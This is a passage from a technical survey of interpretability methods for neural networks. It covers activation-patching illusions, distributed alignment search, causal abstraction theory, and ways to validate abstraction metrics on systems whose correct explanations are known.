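A replacement can also be too mild to remove the information being studied, and the ablation then cannot show which components carry it. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that writes formulas to fit data. Resampling every component should have stopped the model from producing the sine operator when needed, but performance stayed high.

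### The subspace-patching illusion

Researchers often patch one direction in an activation instead of the whole vector, because a concept may occupy only part of a component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a patch can produce the expected output through a dormant pathway.

Let h_A and h_B be the activations on prompts A and B, and let v be a direction of length one. Patching from A into B along v gives

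h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v.

Now combine two perpendicular directions of length one, v = (c + m)/√2. Activations along c differ between the prompts by δ = c·h_A − c·h_B, but later layers ignore this direction. Activations along m are the same on both prompts, but a change along m would affect the output. The difference along v is then δ/√2, so the patch adds

(δ/√2) × (c + m)/√2 = (δ/2)(c + m).

Patching c or m alone would not change the output, because c has no effect on later layers and the two prompts have the same value along m. Patching along their combination does change the output, because the prompts' difference along c produces a change along m.

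For example, suppose a small linear network turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and computes the output as 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. The output appears to depend on x through h₃, since h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0. If we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Changing the input to 5 would give the same output, but the patch leaves h₃ unchanged.

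MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, a matrix in each layer maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues tested MLP 8, which comes after the IOI heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and before the name movers. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They found the directions in the table with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have a desired effect when patched.

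| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP 8 activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

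Patching all of MLP 8 slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. Removing the ignored part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, as the derivation predicts. The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream did not depend on an ignored part.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. The MLP's input contains the communicated feature, so some direction in its hidden layer will vary with that feature. Its output matrix can write to almost any direction in the stream, including the one the later component reads. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

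The illusion is also relevant to editing facts. Makelov and colleagues found that patching certain directions in GPT-2 XL changed a recalled fact, and showed that such a patch corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's weights. This helps explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

### The case against calling it an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that these patches reveal real facts about distributed representations. Natural activations occupy only a small region of activation space, and that region need not be perpendicular to the directions that later weights ignore. A direction that follows the natural variation will therefore usually have a component that later weights ignore. Researchers who reject directions for having such a component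 will also reject good explanations.

They make this point with the small linear network. The direction (0, 0, 1), which isolates h₃ and was supposed to be the uncontroversial one, is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 with only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ counts as an illusion by this test.

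This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5. Rescaling therefore removes the failure, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would strengthen their objection. However, the supposedly illusory direction then passes the test as well, because in a network with a single output every remainder points along (0, 2, 1). The test cannot separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues' criticism of the test still holds for this network.

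Their deeper objection is that whether a direction is dormant can depend on the choice of coordinates. After a rotation of the hidden space, the same network computes x − x + x. The supposedly illusory direction is now an ordinary unit that varies with the input and affects the output, and another unit cancels it. The network's behaviour is no reason to prefer the original coordinates. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network and acknowledge that MLP 8 could also contain two useful signals that cancel. They consider this unlikely, partly because the same argument would imply cancelling signals in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. To remove the distinction between dormant and active directions in a transformer, one would also have to mix the coordinates of the MLP with those of the residual stream.

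Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. The learned direction in MLP 8 flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions, in a model that solves about 92 per cent of the examples. They regard this as a failure to find relevant structure. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial if the model was almost undecided. For example, lowering the probability of one of two names from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues trained each factual patch's direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so success there is no evidence that the direction generalises.

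The objection about factual recall seems right. The small number of flips on IOI is less damaging, because several heads share the name-position signal and the logit difference averaged about 3.5, which is a large margin. The result with random weights is the best evidence that the direction is misleading. If the effect occurs without training the MLP, it cannot show what the MLP learned. The patch still shows that the direction can influence the output, which is all that some studies claim.

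### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Patching h₃ in the linear network also creates an off-distribution state. Copying its value from the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5), although h₁ and h₃ are equal on every natural run. Grant and colleagues would call this divergence harmless, because changing h₁ has no effect on the output. They define the behavioural null-space as the set of changes that don't change the output for any activation under consideration.

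By this definition, the illusory state (3, 2, 1) is harmless too. It differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), and the output weights turn that difference into 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. But it is misleading about which hidden unit carries x. Grant and colleagues therefore hold that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A divergence can undermine a claim about a layer's parts without undermining a claim about what the layer computes as a whole.

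They call a divergence pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or creates changes in behaviour that appear only in other contexts. In their example, a network receives four numbers (a, b, c, d) and has three hidden units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network chooses class A if any unit is positive. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which makes u₁ positive, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which makes u₂ positive. For class B they are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which leave all three units at zero. The class A mean minus the class B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

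Adding this difference to either class B activation changes the answer to A. In the first case, the only active unit is u₃, which is inactive on every natural input. In the second, the hidden units become (0.25, 0, 0), the same values that a natural member of class A produces. The intervention therefore works through a dormant pathway on one input and through the usual pathway on the other, and one cannot tell from the answers alone which pathway was used.

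Such a patch can also have effects that the experimenter does not see. In an extension of the example, a signal from elsewhere in the network can push the answer to a third class, C. Once the patch has switched on u₃, the signal needed to do this is weaker than in any natural run. An experimenter who tests only contexts without that signal will think the patch is safe.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the directions to patch, called the counterfactual latent loss. If a patch is meant to produce a state with certain values of the variables under study, they average natural activations that have those values and use the average as a target. The loss penalises both the distance from the target and any difference in direction:

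½‖patched − target‖² − ½ cos(patched, target).

Giving this penalty a small weight moved patched activations in a 7-billion-parameter model closer to the natural distribution without making the patches less accurate. When Grant and colleagues trained with a version of the penalty alone in a small synthetic network, the divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007 and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The learned directions also transferred better to classes outside the training data. But the penalty treats harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

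### Planting pathways in real models

Researchers usually cannot tell whether a successful patch used the model's normal mechanism, because they do not know that mechanism in advance. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream across 928 configurations, mainly on subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she".

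Each planted unit switches on only when the activation along some direction exceeds a threshold set slightly above the largest value on any benchmark prompt. The pathways are therefore inactive on those prompts and leave the model's answers unchanged. Liu and Chen could disable the pathways and rerun any intervention. They counted a patch as a wrong-mechanism success when it produced the desired answer with the pathways enabled but not with them disabled.

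Some of the planted units wrote directly to the model's output, some drove a single existing neuron, and some spread their effect over 64 neurons. In the hardest version, the units spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range, so only the combination of activations was unnatural.

Liu and Chen found that a patched activation's distance from natural ones was a poor guide to whether it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored each distance measure by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success was further away than a randomly chosen genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from the local natural surface scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations,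 perhaps because a small push could trigger a planted pathway while a genuine change of answer needed a larger one. A test by Grant and colleagues, which adds the unnatural part of an activation to natural runs and measures the change in output, scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the patch:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural runs that give the same answer as the patched run.
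2. Repeat the patch while keeping every later neuron within its range.
3. Measure how much of the answer's logit advantage disappears, as a fraction of the typical advantage on natural runs.

This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. These scores are high partly by design, because for some pathways the second step is nearly the same as switching them off. When every neuron stayed in range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that first moves later activations onto the local natural surface raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. But it scored only 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen and 0.57 on pronouns in GPT-2, so no version of the test reliably detects unnatural combinations of normal values.

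Training a direction made successes through the wrong mechanism much more common. On the pronoun task, when pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes relied mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. Gradient descent finds any direction that gives the desired answer, and a planted shortcut can be easier to use than the normal mechanism.

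In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in later layers during training. The share of pronoun successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty helped little when they kept DAS from using the directions that normally carry the signal. DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92 per cent of its remaining pronoun successes still relied on the planted pathways.

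### How common the problem is

Liu and Chen also applied their test to the unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if keeping later neurons in range lowered the logit advantage by more than its typical natural size. For whole-activation patches, average-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

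They then repeated the restricted search, in which DAS cannot use the direction it found first or the directions along which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with one leading direction excluded, DAS still succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes was suspicious. The useful signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

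Qwen was the exception. On agreement, 49 of 154 successes were suspicious with one leading direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. On pronouns, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases came from patches at the final token after layer 20 and involved normally active neurons outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because keeping neurons in range can also trigger responses in later layers, which would distort the measurement.

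The low rates are evidence only about pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6 per cent when the neurons stayed within them. Ordinary patches on these simple tasks therefore seem rarely to succeed by pushing individual neurons out of range, but we don't know how often they succeed through unnatural combinations of normal values. The risk of success through the wrong mechanism is higher when researchers train a direction to produce a particular answer, especially if they have excluded the directions that the model normally uses.

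Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to search, so their results don't show how common the illusion is inside MLP layers. Their test might also miss the illusion in MLP 8. The patch there takes an unusual route through the MLP but writes to roughly the same direction that the name movers normally read, so the neurons in later layers could all stay within their natural ranges.

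## Testing a simpler model against the network

Patching a component measures how much it affects the output, but researchers usually also want to know what the network is computing. They may suspect, for instance, that a network decides whether two pairs of objects match by first comparing the objects within each pair. Causal abstraction is a way to test this. Researchers write the suspected algorithm as a small causal model, state which parts of the network correspond to its variables, and check whether corresponding interventions on the model and the network have matching results.

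### The definition

Call the network the low-level model L and the algorithm the high-level model H. A causal abstraction needs two maps:

- The state map τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm.
- The intervention map ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

For every intervention i that ω covers, the maps must satisfy

τ(state of L under i) = state of H under ω(i).

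Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, credit this condition to Rubenstein and colleagues, who called it an exact transformation in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*.

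An exact transformation can mix the low-level variables in any way. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable depends only on its own group of low-level variables. The groups can't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger and colleagues, final version 2025) shows that every constructive abstraction combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

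*Causal Abstraction* also extends the theory to concepts spread over overlapping sets of neurons. An ordinary intervention replaces a neuron's function with a constant, which overwrites everything the neuron encodes. The paper therefore allows operations that turn an old function into a new one, provided they combine as ordinary interventions do. For example, two operations on different variables must give the same result in either order. This version of the theory is one of several, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many of them are special cases of a single definition in category theory.

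The test doesn't require noise, because its condition compares two calculations case by case. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave probability out because neural networks are deterministic. Causal faithfulness is also unnecessary, because nobody infers causal arrows from independences. The network's arrows come from its weights, and the algorithm's arrows are the hypothesis under test. Overlap isn't needed either, since the experimenter creates any missing combination of values. Modularity is still essential, and the high-level variables must be independently fixable, which is guaranteed if they correspond to groups that share no neurons.

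### Interchange interventions

A network has far too many possible interventions to try them all. Researchers usually test only interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose result the algorithm predicts:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm on the source and record the value of the variable under test. Then run it on the base with that variable set to the recorded value.
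3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that correspond to the variable. Then run it on the base with those activations copied in.
4. Count a success if the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of successes. It is an estimate from a sample of input pairs, so it needs a confidence interval.

A simpler model of the two-copy network is the algorithm X → M → Y, in which M copies the coin and Y copies M. Suppose first that M corresponds to H2 alone. The algorithm predicts both ordinary outputs correctly. The table gives its predictions under interchange, then the network's output when the experimenter copies only H2 and when they copy both hidden units.

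| Base | Source | Algorithm | Network, H2 copied | Network, H1 and H2 copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | Heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With H2 alone, the algorithm passes three of the four tests, an accuracy of 75 per cent. It fails when the base is heads and the source is tails, because H1 still carries the heads value to the output. But even a unit with no effect on the output would score 50 per cent, because two of the tests copy an activation into a run on the same input and, by composition, can't fail.

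If M corresponds to H1 and H2 together, the algorithm passes all four tests. If we also set M to 1 for the two pairs of values that never occur naturally, so that M is 1 whenever at least one unit is 1, the abstraction holds for every setting of the two units. The interchange tests alone would not have justified this choice, because networks with Y := H1 AND H2 or Y := H1 also pass them. Passing all four tests supports the claim that the two units together carry the coin's value to the output, but it does not show how the output combines them.

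### Distributed alignment search

Often no group of whole neurons corresponds to a variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes p AND q. Its hidden units are approximately

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It gives the right answer on all four inputs.

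Suppose the algorithm stores p and q separately, and we match p with h₁ and q with h₂. If the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1, copying p from the source should make the answer "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is "false". This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source for p, so the alignment scores 94 per cent even though it is wrong.

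The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second exactly q. Copying the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives the right answer in every case.

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates each variable of the algorithm will have.
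2. Run the network on a base and a source, and apply the current rotation to both sets of activations.
3. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation, and let the network finish the run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After training, measure interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

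In the two-copy network, the natural hidden states (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie along one diagonal. A search with a single coordinate can find that diagonal and pass all four tests. Copying the coordinate changes both hidden units, so this solution in effect treats them as one variable.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on hierarchical equality, a task from developmental psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found an alignment with 100 per cent accuracy between the network and an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results.

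They also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS again reached 100 per cent, this time for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. However, they could split this apparent variable into separate representations of the two words, so the network had stored the information needed to work out the relation, but not the relation itself. They could not split the comparisons in the equality network this way.

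A perfect score can therefore give the wrong impression of what a layer has already computed. It can also come from the wrong mechanism, as the directions DAS learned often did in models with planted pathways.

### Inputs that are always equal

An abstraction can pass its tests even if it represents the wrong variable as the cause of the output. For example, a network might have inputs X1 and X2, hidden units X3 := X1 and X4 := X2, and output X5 := X3, with X1 and X2 equal on every input under consideration. The output comes from X1, and X2 has no effect on it.

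In a simpler model, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, each variable copies the one before. Y1 corresponds to X2, Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, and interventions on Y2 correspond to interventions on X3. On the input (0, 0), setting X3 to 1 makes the network's output 1, so the translated state is (0, 1, 1). The simpler model gives the same state when Y1 is 0 and Y2 is set to 1. Every other intervention on the hidden variable also matches, on both possible inputs. The abstraction therefore passes, even though it wrongly treats X2 as the source of the output. On the input (1, 0), which is not one of the two possible inputs, it would predict an output of 0, while the network would give 1.

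One reply is that a wrong prediction for (1, 0) is unremarkable, because every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. Unless every input has been tested, someone could construct a second network that agrees with the first on all the tested inputs and differs on a new one. But the puzzle is mainly about mechanism. X2 does nothing to produce the output, even on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The simpler model treats X2 as a cause, and its wrong prediction results from that mistake.

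Another reply is to add a condition to the explanation, such as "provided that X1 = X2". Networks do learn mechanisms that work only on typical inputs, so rejecting every explanation with a limited range would be too strict. The condition makes the explanation's predictions correct, but X2 is still not the cause.

The puzzle depends on a short list of permitted interventions, because nobody intervened on Y1. If an experimenter sets X2 alone to 0 on the input (1, 1), the output stays at 1, but the simpler model predicts 0. A researcher can always run this test on a network, but it requires a pair of inputs that never occurs, so they must accept off-distribution evidence. The same problem could arise in a language model study if every prompt about France is in French and every other prompt is in English. An abstraction could then represent an effect of the topic as an effect of the language.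 Here the researcher can fix this by writing English prompts about France.

### An alignment map can fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. A researcher could transform a layer with any invertible function, apply the interchange to the transformed coordinates, and transform back. Such a function is called an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if alignment maps are unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

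1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely give each prompt a different final vector, which supports the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for whole layers of a randomly initialised transformer.

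The proof constructs the alignment map one layer at a time. A countable set of inputs produces countably many natural states in a layer, but a single real number has uncountably many possible values. The map can therefore encode the whole state in every coordinate, so each coordinate determines every variable of the algorithm. An interchange combines coordinates from different inputs into combinations that no natural state has. For each new combination, the proof picks an unused state of the layer from which the network produces the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption ensures that enough such states exist.

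The trick works in a version of the two-copy network where the hidden units can hold any real number and Y is 1 if H1 + H2 is greater than ½, and 0 otherwise. Matching M with H2 alone still fails the test with a heads base and a tails source. The test passes with an alignment map that swaps (1, 0) with (0, 0.2) and leaves every other hidden state unchanged, if M is matched with the second coordinate of the mapped state. Copying that coordinate from the source gives (1, 0), which becomes (0, 0.2) when the map is undone, so the output is 0, as the algorithm predicts. The other three tests still pass.

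The network is the same as before, and no input produces the state (0, 0.2). The only reason to choose that state is that the network outputs 0 there, so the alignment map in effect contains a table of the algorithm's answers.

The full construction needs exact real numbers. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so one coordinate on a real computer can't encode every prompt. So Sutter and colleagues also tested whether flexible maps can be learned in practice. They compared no transformation, a linear transformation like the one in DAS, and a nonlinear one computed by an invertible neural network.

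Sutter and colleagues tested a three-layer network on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the comparisons are no longer represented there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached more than 80 per cent in untrained networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps, because the hidden layers seem to contain the first object's identity.

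The next experiments used the IOI task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second clause begins with the first or the second name. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models and less accurate for the two smallest models after training. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

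The results for untrained models go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But the nonlinear maps failed when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts, so they must have learned something about the particular names rather than a general way to change which name the model chooses.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without elaborate maps, several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

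The two usual strategies for explaining a network both gave multiple explanations when tested on XOR. The first strategy finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets its parts. Many different circuits reproduced XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. Only two algorithms for XOR were tested, and both had perfect interchange accuracy, each in several different places in the network.

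The number of interpretations is less surprising given how little the task constrains them. XOR has four inputs, so each neuron takes at most four values. If all four differ, a researcher can label them to match any of the 14 non-constant Boolean functions of two inputs. Each neuron's labels must also be consistent with those of the neurons before and after it, but this still leaves a lot of freedom in such a small network.

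Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The second criterion seems too strict. In the two-copy network, X → H1 → Y and X → H2 → Y both reproduce the output when the other hidden unit is set to 0, and both routes exist. Listing both would be more complete than choosing one. Different algorithms are a bigger problem because they imply different intermediate values in the network. For example, one way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

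It is unclear whether the problem gets better or worse in larger models. A richer task has more inputs to test an algorithm on, but a larger network also has more places where it might fit by chance.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so, but understanding the network would require stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence that agree.

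In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without choosing a candidate algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. Then they check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if the network's own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time.

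They tested the method on transformers they had built by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the six algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the IOI task, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family. It was 0.13 between the two families, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. The method still has some of the earlier difficulties, because it needs a correct circuit to make the variants and measures similarity with linear maps.

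### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem but don't think it undermines causal abstraction. They connect it to a philosophical debate from the 1980s and 1990s, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. The theorem shows that even this stronger requirement is easy to meet if nothing restricts how we divide the system into parts.

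Two circuits for hierarchical equality illustrate the issue. Circuit A calculates whether the first pair of objects matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares the results. Circuit B calculates whether the first pair matches, then calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. B has no variable for the second pair, but we can recover one because the second pair matches exactly when B's first variable equals its final answer. With this translation, A is an abstraction of B.

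The translated interventions are strange, however. In circuit A, a researcher can set the first comparison to "different" by fixing one variable. In circuit B, they must fix the first variable and also replace the function that computes the answer with one that outputs "true" if the second pair differs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that B uses A's algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation can be used to control B and to correctly answer every "what if" question posed in terms of A. Many people would say that B does not use the algorithm, but the three researchers think the intuition that something is missing is about good explanation, which needs more than implementation. People usually observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on new inputs, after further training, or on a task with no precise boundaries.

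Their example is a child who has learned hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child uses A's algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too, because only the input to one comparison has changed. If the child fails, the original test did not measure what we thought it did. An explanation that depends on a contrived translation is unlikely to support such predictions.

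For the same reason, the most accurate abstraction isn't always the best. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. A simpler algorithm without the exception fits slightly less well, but it lets us say that the network has misrepresented the pair, and it may predict more about new cases.

This separation of implementation from explanation seems right, but it makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm much weaker. In the two-copy network with the swapped states, the map shows how to get any desired output, but a researcher could have found those states by searching for them directly, without any algorithm. If implementation guarantees only control, a perfect interchange score with an unrestricted map provides little reason to prefer one algorithm to another. The evidence has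 to come from the map's success on inputs that were not used to find it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that the required maps are hard to find, and that training nonlinear maps with several layers could not produce them. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but it doesn't fit the rest of Sutter and colleagues' results, in which such maps reached near-perfect accuracy on hierarchical equality and IOI.

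### Which maps to allow

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. A later layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so it can easily extract a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on new variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

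Networks can also store information nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can encode a symbol's position in the length of a vector and the symbol's identity in the vector's direction, so one direction can hold several values. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly. That is weak evidence that there are none, since most studies have looked only for linear variables.

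Linear maps can also be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps' accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. They compare this to an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed measuring the probe's complexity or testing it on random labels, but they never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice of map has to depend on what is known about the features.

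Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with an abstraction in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They find that a change of coordinates is certain to preserve this abstraction if it makes an invertible change within each block and then reorders the coordinates. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction built on those blocks.

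An example with two binary variables shows what can go wrong. It replaces (x₁, x₂) with (y₁, y₂), where y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of setting a variable to a constant. The first concept, x₁, also depends on both new coordinates, so the two concepts no longer have separate blocks.

This result is useful for comparing two models once researchers have found the blocks. In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between independently trained models and approximately preserved their effects. The theorem does not determine which map to use in the first place. If each neuron is a block, it rules out the contrived swap in the two-copy network, but also the 20-degree rotation that revealed p and q. If the whole layer is one block, it permits both.

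Testing on new inputs is a more direct safeguard, but the new inputs have to differ in a way that matters. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps looked perfect on familiar names and did well on unseen prompts containing those names, but they failed on unseen names.

### Trying the metrics on known systems

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a trained network, so they can't easily check whether a high-scoring explanation is correct. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of ten systems with known explanations. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, several electronic circuits, a transformer compiled from a program, and the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that standard neuroscience methods had failed to explain in an earlier study. Each system has a correct high-level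 model and at least one incorrect one, and the paper uses these models to compare more than 30 metrics.

Metrics based only on outputs, correlations or information content were unreliable, because a wrong model can match the network on all of these. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best. The comparison then included six cases designed to contain a subtle error, such as an influence from a variable that the explanation leaves out. Interchange accuracy detected the error in only two of the six. It compares only outputs, so it can miss a mistake in an intermediate variable, and it doesn't test variables outside the explanation.

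Their own metric, the causal abstraction error, detected all six errors. It applies matching interventions to the two models, often on several variables at once, and averages the difference between the results. It also randomly changes the variables that the explanation leaves out, which should have no effect if they are irrelevant. Without this step, which resembles a test of circuit faithfulness, the metric missed two of the errors.

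In the two-copy network, the extra step shows that the model in which only H2 drives Y is wrong. That model leaves out H1, but changing H1 from 0 to 1 on a tails run changes the output. A metric that tested only H2 could also detect the mistake, but only if it included the one informative pair of base and source.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the incorrect models. The number needed depends mainly on how often the incorrect model gives a wrong answer. In the compiled transformer, which ranks the items in a list, one incorrect model was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. Detecting this with 95 per cent reliability took about 2.5 interventions for each item in the list, so a list of 12 needed about 30. Detecting an incorrect model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of random interventions.

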